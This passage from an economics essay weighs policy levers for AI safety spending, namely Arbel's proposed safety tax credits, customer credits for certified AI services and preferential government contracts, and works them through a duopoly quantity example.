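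The main objection is that a company could claim the credit for work that mostly improves its product. Arbel proposes audits to prevent this and doubts that companies would design elaborate schemes to redirect a modest subsidy. But even without a scheme, a company could claim the credit for tests it would have run anyway, which would cost taxpayers money without making anything safer.

Unlike the current rules, a tax credit would require an official definition of safety spending and a figure that tax inspectors could check. Rivals still wouldn't see that figure unless the law made companies publish it.

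Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who buy certified AI services, such as 10% of the price. Because this reward grows with sales, it could affect which developer leads. Suppose only A seeks certification in the quantity example, and the checks cost A 12 per unit. Without a credit, A sells 32 and B sells 44. A credit of 12 per unit would cancel A's added cost, so both would sell 40 again and neither would have an advantage. Taxpayers would pay 480.

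With a credit of only 10%, A would sell 32.8 and earn about 1,195, well below the 1,600 it would earn without certification. It wouldn't apply unless customers valued the certificate for its own sake. A credit much larger than the cost of the checks would work like an export subsidy and push A towards the leader's output.

Governments can reward developers more selectively through public purchasing. Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", developers that showed leadership in safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. The government could inspect a developer's safety work before signing a contract, and withhold the contract if it found too little.

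Such a contract could also determine which developer leads. In the quantity example, A gained the leader's profit if it was bound to deliver at least 60 units, and a long government contract for a fixed volume is one way to bind it. If the government announced the contract, B would see it and plan around it. A government that awarded large contracts on the basis of safety could therefore make the safer developer the leader in scale, without setting a tariff or a safety budget. This would depend on the contract being hard to cancel and adding to A's total sales instead of replacing sales to other customers.
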